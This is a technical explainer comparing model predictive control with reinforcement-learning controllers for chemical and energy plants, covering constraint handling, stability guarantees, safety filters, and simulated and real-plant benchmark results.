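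In each plan the feed afterwards stays at 2.5 or returns to it, and the sums include those later minutes. The first plan never goes below the target feed and leaves the column above its limit for a long time. The third gives the smallest excess, but it is only slightly smaller than the second's and requires a much deeper cut in feed. The choice between the plans depends on the weights T, R and S, but it makes no difference for this minute because all three begin with a feed of 4. The controller sends 4 to the plant, discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again a minute later.

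If the pressure drop must never exceed 10, the column has to run with back-off. A sudden rise of d to 1 adds at most 0.68 to the pressure drop, provided the controller reacts at full speed. The operator would have to hold y at 9.32 and the feed at 4.66 whenever d is zero, which reduces the feed by about 7%. Few plants would give up that much feed if exceeding the limit for a few minutes only made separation slightly worse, but the loss may be worthwhile when the limit is near a safety trip.

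If a soft limit uses a squared penalty, a controller that weighs the penalty directly against profit will always exceed the limit slightly, because the first small excess adds almost no penalty. If each unit of feed earns 1 and the penalty is the square of the excess, the column settles at y = 10.25. Multiplying the penalty by ten only reduces the excess to 0.025. A penalty proportional to the excess eliminates it if the rate is high enough (above 0.5 per unit in this example), and at least one product in the 1999 survey used such a penalty. Rewards for training learned policies often include penalties too, and the designer has to choose their size in much the same way.

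Weights also produce compromises that nobody wants. Suppose the next unit needs a feed of at least 3 to keep running. With d = 1, a feed of 3 would put the pressure drop at 11, so the column cannot meet both limits. If both limits are soft and have equal weight, the best compromise is a feed of 2.6 and a pressure drop of 10.2, which violates both limits.

Ranking the constraints gives a clearer result. The engineer puts the flooding limit first, so the controller settles at a feed of 2.5 and a pressure drop of 10, relaxing only the less important limit. HIECON and the closely related IDCOM-M ranked their hard constraints and could drop the lowest when the problem became infeasible. DMC-plus, another product in the survey, chose the steady state by solving a series of problems, starting with the most important CVs and holding those results fixed while it improved the others. With ranking,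 engineers must decide in advance which limit to relax, and operators can read that decision more easily than a set of weights.

Some situations have no acceptable compromise, such as when a liquid level keeps rising or falling because the flows in and out don't balance. If DMC-plus could not find a steady state that balanced such a variable, it switched itself off with a warning. The PID loops underneath continue to run, and Darby and colleagues note that a modern DCS can switch to a fallback control scheme designed for this situation.

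### Changing a limit

Suppose the lighter feed persists and the column has settled at u = 2.5 and y = 10. An operator who sees signs of flooding lowers the limit on the pressure drop to 9. At the next execution the target calculation reads

maximize u, subject to 2u + 5 ≤ 9 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 6

and gives u = 2. Nobody has to change the model or retune the controller, because the limit is a number in the problem that the controller solves afresh every minute. The calculation also shows the price of the change. Each unit taken off the limit costs half a unit of feed.

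The controller cannot meet the new limit at first. The pressure drop is 10, and even the fastest cut in feed lowers it only to 9.6 after one minute and 8.88 after two. If the limit were hard, the operator's cautious adjustment would have left the controller without a solution. With a soft limit, the feed starts to fall immediately, at a rate that depends on the weights. If the controller moves to 2 and stays there, the pressure drop is still about 9.5 after three minutes.

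### What the stability proofs assume

Two mathematical properties would make these calculations more trustworthy. A controller is recursively feasible if, once it has a plan within all the limits, it is guaranteed to have one at every later execution. It is stable if, after a small disturbance, the plant stays near its target and returns to it. *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) reviews the theory for both properties, and the textbook by Rawlings and colleagues sets out the assumptions.

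The basic proofs assume that the model is exact, that nothing disturbs the plant, that the controller knows the plant's full state, and that the solver finds the optimum. A feasible plan must exist at the start, and the cost of each step must grow with distance from the target. Each plan must also end in a terminal region around the target. Inside this region, some way of controlling the plant must respect every limit, keep the plant in the region, and reduce an additional cost on the final state at each step by at least that step's cost.

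Feasibility follows from a simple construction. Take the plan from the last execution, remove the move already made, and add one more move from the method known to work in the terminal region. The result meets all the limits, so the new problem has at least one solution. The same plan also shows that the cost must decrease:

V(next) ≤ V(now) − ℓ(now)

Here V is the lowest achievable cost from the current state and ℓ is the cost of the current step. V cannot fall below zero, so the step costs must shrink towards zero, which means the plant approaches its target.

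On the example column, these assumptions hold as long as d stays at zero. With the plant at u = 5 and y = 10, staying there is feasible at every execution. The change in d breaks the assumption that nothing disturbs the plant, and in the same minute no plan can meet the hard limit. Robust versions of the theory allow for disturbances up to a stated size by tightening the limits in advance, much as the back-off of 0.68 does. The other remedy is to soften the output limits. The controller then always has a move to make, but the output is no longer guaranteed to stay within its limit.

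MPC therefore enforces limits on MVs more reliably than limits on CVs. The controller never sends an MV value outside its limits, so those limits hold whatever the plant does, but a CV limit holds only if the model is good enough and the disturbance small enough. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the same qualification when it contrasts MPC with RL, stating that MPC can guarantee that it satisfies constraints with respect to a particular model. That is still an advantage over a neural network used alone, which computes its moves without checking them against the limits.

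### What commercial products do

Nikolaou writes that industry had used constrained MPC successfully for almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous proof of its stability. Most of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey lacked even nominal stability.

MPC can be unstable even with a perfect model, because the controller predicts only as far as its horizon. In a steam boiler, adding cold water makes the bubbles in the drum shrink, so the water level falls before it rises. A controller with a very short horizon would predict only the fall, so when the level was low it would cut the water, and the drum would slowly empty. A longer horizon fixes this, but an engineer has to know how long it must be, and limits can change the required length. Hard output limits are especially risky on processes that first respond in the wrong direction. Qin and Badgwell warn that enforcing the limits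 on such processes can make the whole loop unstable.

Engineers therefore relied on simulation. They checked how each CV responded to disturbances and setpoint changes, and what the controller did when the plant broke a major limit. Then they changed the strength and speed of the most important responses in the simulated plant to see how much model mismatch the tuning could tolerate. Such tests can cover only a sample of the possible situations. If each of a controller's 20 CVs can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or between the two, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Many can never occur, but too many remain to test one by one.

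Only Honeywell's RMPCT used an estimate of the model's uncertainty to set its tuning automatically, by optimizing for the worst case. Some products did not solve the QP exactly. DMC-plus fixed any input that was about to pass its limit and repeated the calculation without it, while PFC ignored the input limits at first and then clipped the result. Both methods keep the inputs within bounds, and Qin and Badgwell found the performance typically acceptable, but the basic proofs do not apply to a controller that does not find the optimum.

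DMC-plus was the one partial exception to the lack of guarantees. It put a heavy weight on the difference between the last planned input and its steady-state target. For a stable process, this is close to requiring that the plan end at the target, and Qin and Badgwell accepted that the weight effectively provided nominal stability. If the plan still ended too far from the target, the controller shut off.

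By 2009 that exception had become common practice. Darby and colleagues report that most MPC products force the planned moves to agree with the steady-state target. They say this is equivalent to a terminal constraint and provides both nominal stability and robust stability, which survives some model mismatch. The 1999 survey's criticism therefore no longer fits most of the products they describe. Their claim is about products in general and rests on earlier theoretical papers, so it does not establish how much mismatch a given refinery's controller can tolerate.

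Other weaknesses had also begun to diminish. More products used state-space models, which represent the internal state of the process and make it easier to include disturbances like d. One of these products planned its moves over an infinite horizon, as Qin and Badgwell had recommended for stability, and estimated disturbances with a Kalman filter. Faster computers let controllers plan more moves and run more often. One application controlled an entire catalytic cracker by moving the valves directly every six seconds, and some vendors offered MPC that ran inside the DCS every second.

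The newer algorithms depend on the model as much as the old ones did. Darby and colleagues insist that engineers cannot simply tune a controller to compensate for a poor model. On the example column, smaller corrections allowed the controller to tolerate a larger model error, but they also slowed its response, and a slower controller needs more back-off.

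## How a learned policy is trained and kept within limits

A learned policy solves no optimization problem in service, so there is no line where an engineer can enter a limit on the pressure drop. Either the limit shapes the policy during training, or separate software corrects the policy's moves afterwards. The assurance varies a great deal between methods, and the column from the previous section is enough to show why. Its pressure drop follows

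y(next) = 0.8y + 0.4u + d

where the disturbance d is normally zero. The limits are 10 on y, 0 to 6 on the feed u, and 1 a minute on changes in the feed.

### States, actions, rewards and values

RL treats control as a sequence of decisions. Each minute the policy receives the state, a set of numbers that describes the plant, and returns an action, which here is the next feed. The theory assumes that the state contains everything needed to predict what follows. For the column, the state must include y, d and the present feed, which is needed because the size of each feed move is limited. If no sensor measures d, the designer can supply the last few values of y and u instead, since d can be inferred from them. Reiter and colleagues note that a short history of measurements is often sufficient.

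The reward expresses what the designer wants. One that pays for feed and charges for flooding is

r = u − λ max(0, y − 10)

where y is the pressure drop at the end of the minute and λ is the penalty per unit of excess. Training tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 minutes ahead counts for 37% of the same reward now.

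*Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines two further quantities that most algorithms estimate. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the controller makes move a in state s and then follows the policy.

Suppose the policy holds the feed at 5 and the column is steady at y = 10. The reward is 5 every minute, so the value is 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. Raising the feed to 6 for one minute earns one extra unit, but the pressure drop rises to 10.4 and takes several minutes to fall back. If λ is 0.6, the discounted penalties add up to 1.15. Q is then 500 + 1 − 1.15 = 499.85, so the extra feed isn't worthwhile.

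The difference between the two moves is only 0.03% of the total value, and the training program has to detect it from samples. Reiter and colleagues warn that when a controller acts at very short intervals, errors in the estimated values can exceed the differences between moves, which makes deep RL useless.

### The training loop

Most recent work on continuous control of process plants uses actor-critic methods, according to Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. These methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic estimates Q. In a widely used version called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), one pass of the loop goes as follows:

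1. The actor computes a feed from the current state, and the program adds random noise to it, so that training includes moves the actor would not otherwise make.
2. The simulator applies this feed and returns the next state and the reward.
3. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, which may hold millions of such records.
4. The program draws a random batch from the buffer. For each record it computes a target, r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the actor's move there. It then adjusts the critic so that Q(s, a) comes closer to the target.
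5. The program calculates from the critic how Q changes with the feed, and adjusts the actor so that its feed shifts in the direction that increases Q.

Slowly updated copies of both networks supply the target in step 4. Without these copies, every update to the critic would also change the target it is trained to match.

If the critic values the steady column at 490 instead of 500, the target is 5 + 0.99 × 490 = 490.1. Moving the estimate all the way to this target removes only 1% of the error, which is one reason training takes so many steps.

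Other algorithms change parts of this loop. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because an actor tends to learn to favor any move that a single critic overvalues. PPO limits how much one update can change the policy. It also discards old records, so it needs more new ones and works best with a fast simulator.

After training, the plant runs only the actor. Any effect the penalty had is spread across the actor's weights, and the number 10 no longer appears anywhere.

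### Simulators and logged data

The random noise in step 1 is the main reason to train away from the plant. Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, argue that random exploration, especially early in training, could cause unacceptable control errors and hazards in a real process. Bloor and colleagues write that process plants typically need limits to hold at every time step, during and after training. Most constrained RL methods, however, limit only the average violation of the finished policy.

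People often call RL "model-free" because the algorithm needs no equations for the plant. Reiter and colleagues point out that many successful model-free applications used a model for training. The training program only has to run this model forward, so the model can contain sudden switches and logical rules that most MPC solvers could not handle. But the policy also adapts to the model's errors.

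For example, suppose training on the column has produced the rule

u = 5 − 0.5(y − 10)

which settles exactly at the limit in the simulator. On the real column, each unit of feed eventually adds 2.5 to the pressure drop instead of 2. The same rule then settles at a feed of 4.4 and a pressure drop of 11.1, and stays there. The MPC in the previous section had the same model error and still reached 10, because its bias correction kept adjusting the target.

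Bloor and colleagues acknowledge that standard RL does not by itself bring a measurement all the way to its setpoint. One remedy they describe is to build the structure of a PID controller into the policy network. Another is domain randomization, which trains the policy on many versions of the simulator, for instance with feed effects from 1.5 to 3. If the policy also receives recent measurements, it can respond according to which version fits them. Domain randomization assumes that the real plant falls within the simulated range.

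Engineers without a simulator can train a policy on the plant's own records, a method called offline RL. Bloor and colleagues cite a project that used only factory data to train a controller for the flatness of rolled steel strip. However, the records only cover what earlier controllers and operators did. Suppose the column's operators always kept the feed between 4 and 5, and the pressure drop never passed 10. More feed brought more reward in every record, so the critic may extrapolate that a feed of 6 is best. The records include no feed above 5 that could correct this estimate.

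Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of moves that are rare in the data. This keeps the policy closer to past practice, which is safer but leaves less room to improve on the old controller.

Records are also a poor way to test a new policy before installing it. The standard method weights each record by how likely the new policy is to make the same move. But most industrial controllers always make the same move in the same state, so if the new policy would make a different one, the record gets zero weight and provides no information. Bloor and colleagues conclude that these methods need more development before process plants can rely on them.

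Lin and colleagues propose gradually handing control to a learned policy in batch processes, which repeat the same recipe. A conventional controller that improves from batch to batch first guides the policy's training offline. During operation, the plant receives a weighted blend of the conventional controller's and the policy's outputs as control passes to the policy.

### Penalties

The simplest place to put a limit is the reward, and the result then depends on the size of λ. With d at zero, the column's reward is 5 a minute at u = 5 and y = 10, and 6 − 2λ a minute at u = 6 and y = 12. If λ is 0.4, the second reward is 5.2, so the best policy runs the column 2 units above its limit indefinitely. If λ is 0.6, the second reward is 4.8, and the best policy stays at u = 5. Training can work perfectly in both cases, and the policy exceeds the limit at λ = 0.4 because the designer set the penalty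 for flooding too low.

The right penalty also changes with market prices. If the feed becomes worth 2 per unit instead of 1, the break-even penalty doubles from 0.5 to 1. A policy retrained with the new price and the old penalty of 0.6 would run at 6.

Random variation requires a much larger penalty. Suppose the pressure drop fluctuates randomly around 2u and no controller can remove the fluctuation. An extra unit of feed adds 1 to the reward every minute and subtracts 2λ in each minute when y is above 10. The average reward is therefore highest when the column is above its limit for a fraction 1/(2λ) of the time. That fraction is 83% for λ = 0.6, and reducing it to 1% takes λ = 50. An MPC that ignored the fluctuation would aim for exactly 10 and exceed it about half the time, so it also needs an adjustment, but the engineer can enter this back-off directly by setting the limit below 10.

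Bloor and colleagues warn that suitable penalties are hard to find and don't guarantee strict compliance. The proportional penalty that kept MPC's predictions within the limit worked because the solver finds the optimum, whereas RL training only approximates it.

### Budgets for violations

Engineers may find it easier to say how much constraint violation they will accept than to choose a penalty weight for it. Constrained RL looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the accepted limit. The usual algorithm adjusts the penalty weight, λ, during training, raising it while the average violation exceeds the limit and lowering it when the violation falls below.

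On the column without fluctuations, the pressure drop is 12 for any λ below 0.5 and 10 for any λ above it. A budget of 0.1 falls between these two outcomes, so λ hovers around 0.5 and training can swing between the two policies instead of settling at a pressure drop of 10.1.

A more serious weakness is that the budget applies to an average. If the limit is 10, a column that always runs at 10.1 meets a budget of 0.1, and so does one that runs at 20 for 1% of the time, about 14 minutes a day, and stays within the limit otherwise. The example column would settle at a pressure drop of 20 if the policy held the feed at 5 after d rose to 2. Bloor and colleagues describe this kind of safety as statistical and consider it typically insufficient for engineering systems.

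A chance constraint is stricter in that it limits how often violations occur. Bloor and colleagues describe a method that tightens the limits during training until the simulated runs stay within the original limits with the required probability. This tightening is the same as back-off. A 99% probability in each minute still permits 14 minutes of violations a day, and the constraint doesn't limit how large they are.

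Another option is to limit the average of the worst outcomes. In the example, the excess averages 10 over the worst 1% of minutes, so a limit of 1 on that average would rule the policy out. The applications Bloor and colleagues describe are in inventory management.

All these assurances apply to the simulator. They apply to the plant only if its disturbances are about as large and as frequent as the simulated ones. Rare events are the hardest to learn from because few of them occur in training.

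### Clipping and safety filters

Software can also correct the policy's move before it reaches the plant, most simply by clipping it. If the network computes a feed of 6.3 and the limit is 6, the software sends 6. If the feed would change by more than the allowed 1, the software reduces the change to 1. Like MPC, clipping guarantees that the MVs stay within their limits, however badly the policy was trained.

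Clipping does not keep the CVs within their limits. A feed of 5 is well within its range, but with d = 1 it would bring the pressure drop to 15, above the limit of 10. Simple rules can help, such as forbidding any increase in feed when y is above 9.5. Bloor and colleagues describe a design that blocks or forces moves depending on how close the plant is to a limit. Such rules react only to the present measurement, so a sudden disturbance can still push the pressure drop past 10.

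A safety filter looks ahead. On the column, the simplest version solves

minimize (u − u_RL)², subject to 0.8y + 0.4u + d ≤ 10

at every step, where u_RL is the feed the policy proposes. If the proposal is safe, the filter leaves it alone. If y is 10, d is zero and the policy proposes 6, the filter sends 5, the nearest feed that keeps the column within its limit.

Two types of safety filter are common. A predictive safety filter also checks that some sequence of later moves would keep the plant safe, much as the feasibility proof for MPC does. A control barrier function restricts how quickly the plant may approach a limit. For example, if the limit is 10, it might let y cover at most half the remaining distance each minute, so y could rise from 9 to no more than 9.5. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that both types require known or identified dynamics. The filter therefore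 reintroduces the model that RL was meant to avoid, along with the model's errors. If the filter's model gives the feed an effect of 0.4 a minute when the real effect is 0.5, a policy that always proposes more feed will hold the column at about 10.4, above the limit.

The filter is subject to the same disturbances as MPC, so it needs the same back-off to guarantee the limit. That back-off reduces feed by 7%, and no policy running under the filter can recover the loss.

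The most profitable operating point is often at a limit, so the filter may also intervene most of the time, in which case it effectively controls the plant. Reiter and colleagues consider it debatable whether it makes sense to train a policy for use under a robust MPC filter when one could train the MPC directly.

Frequent intervention also complicates training. If the policy proposes 6 and the filter sends 5, the reward results from a feed of 5, but a badly written training program credits it to 6. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) addresses this with an extra term that rewards the policy for proposing moves close to those the filter would send.

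Some recent filters work without an explicit model, but at present they give weaker assurance. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the form of a quadratic program but learns its coefficients by RL. It gives a condition that, if met, certifies that the filter stays safe. The tests used benchmark tasks, and the certificate does not yet account for uncertainty in the system, as a refinery would need it to. *FAITH* (2026) trains one network to classify moves as safe or unsafe and another to correct them, followed by clipping. Its guarantee holds only up to the networks' learning errors.

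### Changing a limit

When an operator changes a limit, MPC uses the new value the next time it runs. A policy trained with a fixed limit has no input for a new one, so engineers have to change the reward, retrain the policy, test it and install it. Reiter and colleagues note that RL may need entirely new training data when the costs or the operating range change.

Designers can avoid much of this by making the limit one of the policy's inputs. In each training run, the program picks a limit at random, say between 8 and 11, and calculates the penalty from it. The operator can then change the limit immediately, much as with MPC. Bloor and colleagues describe the same technique for setpoints and call it goal-conditioned RL. At any given limit, the policy is only as reliable as its training around that value, and a limit of 7 would be outside the trained range. For a controller with 20 adjustable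 limits, the training would also have to cover combinations of them.

A safety filter enforces a new limit immediately. But the policy still proposes feeds that suit the old limit, and the filter cuts them back every minute until someone retrains the policy.

### Learning inside MPC

Designers can also keep the limits in MPC and use learning for the parts that MPC does less well, most obviously the model. A neural network fitted to plant data can represent the column's changing behavior near flooding. Operators can still change any limit immediately. The MV limits always hold, and the CV limits hold as far as the learned model is correct.

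This design loses some of MPC's advantages. When the model is a neural network, the optimization problem is generally no longer convex, and the model's internal states may have no physical meaning. The robust guarantees also require a bound on the prediction error, which fitting a network to data does not automatically provide.

RL can also train a critic to estimate how good the final predicted state is. Using this estimate as the terminal cost lets MPC plan over a shorter horizon and still account for later consequences.

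RL can also tune the MPC. Training then adjusts the MPC's parameters, instead of a network's weights, based on the plant's rewards. Reiter and colleagues review a theoretical result showing that an MPC with a wrong model can still produce the best possible policy if its costs are modified in the right way. The proof requires the predicted values to stay finite, and the modified costs must be flexible enough to make up for the model's errors.

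If RL changes only the objective, the limits hold on the same terms as in ordinary MPC, but stability must be checked again because the proofs place conditions on the objective. Reiter and colleagues warn that explainability and safety suffer if RL is also allowed to change the model or the limits. For instance, training might raise the limit in the software to 11 to compensate for a model that predicts too much flooding. The column might run well, but the number on the operator's screen would be misleading.

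This arrangement also makes exploration safer. The training program can add randomness to the MPC's objective instead of to the move itself, so every trial move still satisfies the limits according to the model. A looser combination keeps the two controllers separate. Bloor and colleagues describe one in which an RL policy schedules production as electricity prices change, while an MPC below it enforces the limits.

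### Networks that imitate MPC

A network can also learn to copy an existing MPC. Engineers solve the MPC problem offline for many states and train the network to reproduce the control moves. The network's main advantage is speed, since even a perfect copy controls the process no better than the original MPC. The extra speed helps mostly with nonlinear MPC or simple hardware.

For linear MPC, engineers can compute the policy exactly instead of training one to approximate it. The best move is a piecewise linear function of the state, so they can calculate all the pieces in advance and store them. But in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of constraints, which makes this impractical for large controllers.

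A network that copies the MPC with only a small error can still break a limit. If the MPC runs the column at u = 5 and the network outputs 5.1, the pressure drop settles at 10.2. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes more generally that keeping approximation errors small is not enough to guarantee stability or that the constraints are met.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, deal with this by designing the MPC to tolerate the network's error from the start. The engineer chooses the largest acceptable error in the move, ε, and calculates how far such errors could push the plant. On the column, the effect after n minutes is at most

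0.4ε(1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹)

which approaches 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the MPC therefore plans for a limit of 9.8 instead of 10 and runs at a feed of 4.9. The network may send anything from 4.8 to 5.0, and the pressure drop stays within 10. This margin costs 2% of the feed.

The margin is this small because past errors fade in this column. If they grew by 20% a minute instead, the factor 0.8 would become 1.2, and the margin after 20 minutes would be about 75ε, or 7.5 against a limit of 10. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can grow with the horizon and, in extreme cases, leave the MPC without a feasible plan.

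Engineers must still show that the network's error never exceeds ε, even at states that were not in the training data. Alsmeier and colleagues use limits on how steeply the MPC's moves and the network's output can change from one state to the next. Suppose neither changes by more than 2 per unit of y, and the network is within 0.05 of the MPC at every training point. The error then changes by at most 4 per unit of y, so at a distance of 0.0125 from the nearest point it can be at most 0.05 + 4 × 0.0125 = 0.1. About 480 evenly spaced points would keep every pressure drop from 0 to 12 within that distance. Two state variables would take about 230,000 points, and each further variable multiplies the number again.

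If these conditions hold, the network is feasible and stable like the MPC, without needing a filter or later testing. The proof also assumes that the model is exact apart from the network's error and that the MPC problem has a solution at the start. A real plant would need an extra margin for model mismatch. In a simulation of a stirred-tank reactor with four states, the network reproduced the MPC's behavior with less computation. A refinery MPC may have hundreds of variables, so covering its states this densely looks unrealistic.

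Statistical checking requires less data but proves less. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also fix the permitted error in advance and tighten the constraints to match. They then train the network, test it, and repeat until it passes. Their guarantee is probabilistic, and they demonstrate it on a numerical example. Earlier work of this kind used Hoeffding's inequality, which relates the failure rate in a random sample to the true failure rate. The inequality requires about 23,000 test states for 99% confidence that the true failure rate is at most one percentage point above the observed rate. The test states also have to be typical of those the plant will visit.

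### Approving a finished policy by testing

Similar statistics can apply to any trained policy, whether or not it copies an MPC. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that approves a policy, rejects it or abstains. If the test abstains, a PID controller or MPC runs the plant. The owner first specifies the conditions the policy must handle. In the experiments, these were 70% normal and 30% stressed, with faults such as noisy sensors and delays. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of these scenarios. It fails a scenario if it gets a low score on a combined measure of limit violations, worst-case results and recovery time.

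Under the theorem, the probability that the test approves an unsafe policy is at most 10%. The theorem assumes that the policy under test comes from the same population as the policies used to calibrate the test, and that calibration uses separate data. On a papermaking simulator and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The test was conclusive for 88.6% of policies.

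These results are useful for screening, but the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The 10% is a share of all the policies tested, so if only one in five passes, up to half of those that pass could be unsafe under the theorem. A correctly approved policy may still fail in up to 5% of scenarios, which for papermaking means as many as one eight-hour run in twenty.

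## Measured comparisons of MPC and learned policies

A policy that passes a safety screening may still run a unit worse than the MPC it would replace. Researchers can test this by running both controllers on the same process with the same disturbances and scoring them the same way, nearly always in simulation. Published results differ on which controller is better, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers gave each one to work with.

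### MPC with a perfect model

A common task in these studies is reference tracking, keeping a measurement at a setpoint that changes from time to time. Toliati, Sobhani and colleagues (2024) studied it for chemical processes in *A comparative study between model predictive control and reinforcement learning*. Reference tracking is also the main test in *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a public set of simulated processes.

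PC-Gym compares learned policies with a nonlinear MPC it calls the oracle. The oracle is given an exact model, the noise-free state of the process, and every disturbance within its horizon in advance. No controller on a real plant has these advantages, so the benchmark measures how far each policy falls below an upper limit. The policies were trained with DDPG, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages varied moves during training. Each was trained for 50,000 steps with a software library's default settings, then tested on following setpoints using noisy measurements. The table shows how far each policy's median score fell below the oracle's on a normalized scale, where zero would mean equal scores.

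| Simulated process | DDPG | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Five-stage extraction column | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| Crystallizer | 0.304 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| Four connected water tanks | 0.950 | 0.579 | 0.743 |

The best policies nearly matched the oracle on the reactor and the extraction column. On the water tanks, SAC and DDPG both settled well away from some of their setpoints, an offset that standard RL does nothing to correct. No algorithm was best on every system, and on the extraction column PPO's gap was more than 200 times SAC's. Each algorithm was trained with only one random seed, so retraining might change the ranking. The score counted only the distance from the setpoint, so it did not penalize violent valve movements, which would be a problem in a real plant.

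In a separate PC-Gym test, two DDPG policies controlled the reactor's concentration while its temperature was supposed to stay between 321 and 327 K. The policy with no penalty for violations in its reward had a violation rate of 7.27%, the one with a penalty had 0.03%, and the oracle had none. Bloor and colleagues define this rate as a share of whole runs, but both figures better fit a share of time steps, with violations in 218 and 1 of the 3,000 steps in 50 runs. If that is right, the first policy may have broken the limits briefly in every run. The policy with the penalty tracked the setpoint less closely than the oracle did under the same limits.

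Direct RL did far worse on a harder process. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia simulated an industrial polymerization reactor with ten state variables, three inputs and several hard limits. Their MPC had the exact model and looked 15 minutes ahead. They also trained 288 RL policies, using 96 combinations of settings for each of three reward designs. Only 58 policies completed all 50 test batches within five hours each, and only two of those 58 broke limits in fewer than 5% of the observed states. The better of the two still broke limits in 1.54% of them, and its batches took longer on average than those run with a fixed, hand-tuned recipe.

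Brandner and Lucia then used RL for a smaller task. The recipe has 14 adjustable numbers, such as how fast to increase the feed and which temperature to hold. The policy set these, while ordinary PI loops handled the moment-to-moment control. All three policies of this kind finished their batches more than an hour faster than the fixed recipe on average, with no violations, though MPC was still the fastest. Training had largely converged after 40,000 iterations, but the researchers had modelled the recipe on the path that an MPC takes, so RL started from a good solution. Fifty batches without a violation are also too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a violation in about one batch in seventeen.

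### How the set-up decides the result

Both of these studies gave MPC the exact simulator model, so RL could not have beaten it by much. The results show how much performance RL loses in training, but not how the two would compare on a plant where the MPC's model is wrong.

A fairer comparison gives both MPC and learned policies only data. *Quantitative Comparison of Model-Free Reinforcement Learning and Data-Driven Model Based Optimal Control* (2022), presented at an AIChE meeting, compared them this way on a stirred-tank reactor, a distillation process, a bioprocess and a polymerization. The algorithms DDPG, SAC and A2C learned policies directly from the data. MPC used models fitted to data, which were either linear models, Gaussian processes (statistical models that estimate their uncertainty) or differential equations represented by a neural network. The study left out models derived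 from physics and chemistry because a plant may not have one. Its criteria included control performance, data efficiency, sensitivity to settings and the frequency of violations. The conference abstract describes this design but gives no scores.

Comparisons in simulation usually leave out what it would take for a real plant to get the training data and the exact model. Each step on PC-Gym's reactor represents 25 seconds, so 50,000 training steps would take about two weeks on a real reactor. Each step on the extraction column represents an hour, so the same number of steps would take almost six years.

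The same learned policy can show a large gain or a small loss, depending on the baseline. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning Methods for Real-Time Optimization of a Chemical Process* tested PPO as the economic optimizer, one layer above MPC. PPO raised profit by 16% over running at maximum production. It beat an optimizer that used a neural network model by 0.6%, but reached only 99.9% of the profit of an optimizer that used a physical model.

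Results also depend on whether the test resembles the training. In another PC-Gym experiment, SAC and DDPG learned to hold a reactor at 340 K while the temperature of the incoming feed changed from 350 K to a random value between 330 and 370 K. Bloor and colleagues then tried a change to 375 K, just outside that range. The gaps to the oracle are on a different scale from those in the table above:

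| Feed temperature after the change | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training range (average of ten tests) | 77 | 139 |
| 375 K (outside the range) | 525 | 408 |

Some of the increase was predictable, because a change to 375 K is larger than any in the training range. But the ranking of the two policies also reversed, so someone who tested only inside the range would have chosen the policy that did worse outside it. SAC's forceful corrections worked well inside the range but made the reactor's temperature spike outside it.

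### A heating network in Darmstadt

The fullest account of a test on real industrial equipment is *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026). It examines how a PPO policy performed on the high-temperature heating network of the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes heat alone. The controller can charge and discharge a storage tank, so the network can generate electricity when the price is high and keep the heat for later. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the equipment that makes heat and the equipment that uses it. The water at the top of the buffer should be at 70 °C when the factory is producing and 55 °C when only the building needs heat.

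Every three minutes, the policy chose one of three settings for each of four devices (two power units, the boiler and the storage tank), which gives 81 combinations. Local controllers still ran the pumps and valves. Software kept each power unit running for at least three hours after it started. It also returned control to the factory's usual rules if the temperature in the middle of the buffer left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production).

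The published comparison is between RL and those rules, so it shows how well RL transfers to real equipment but not whether it beats MPC. The same factory has also tested MPC. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) released data in *Supplementary Material* from RL, MPC and a market-based controller, each run both in simulation and on the real network.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
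|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean running time of power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature than the rules did. On the real network, it cost about 4% more than the rules, and the temperature shortfall was three times as large. It ran stably throughout, its emissions were still slightly lower, and the power units ran for much longer at a time than in simulation. The colder water had a large effect on the total reward. From simulation to the real network, average daily penalties rose from about 20 to 32 for the rules and from 15 to 99 for the policy.

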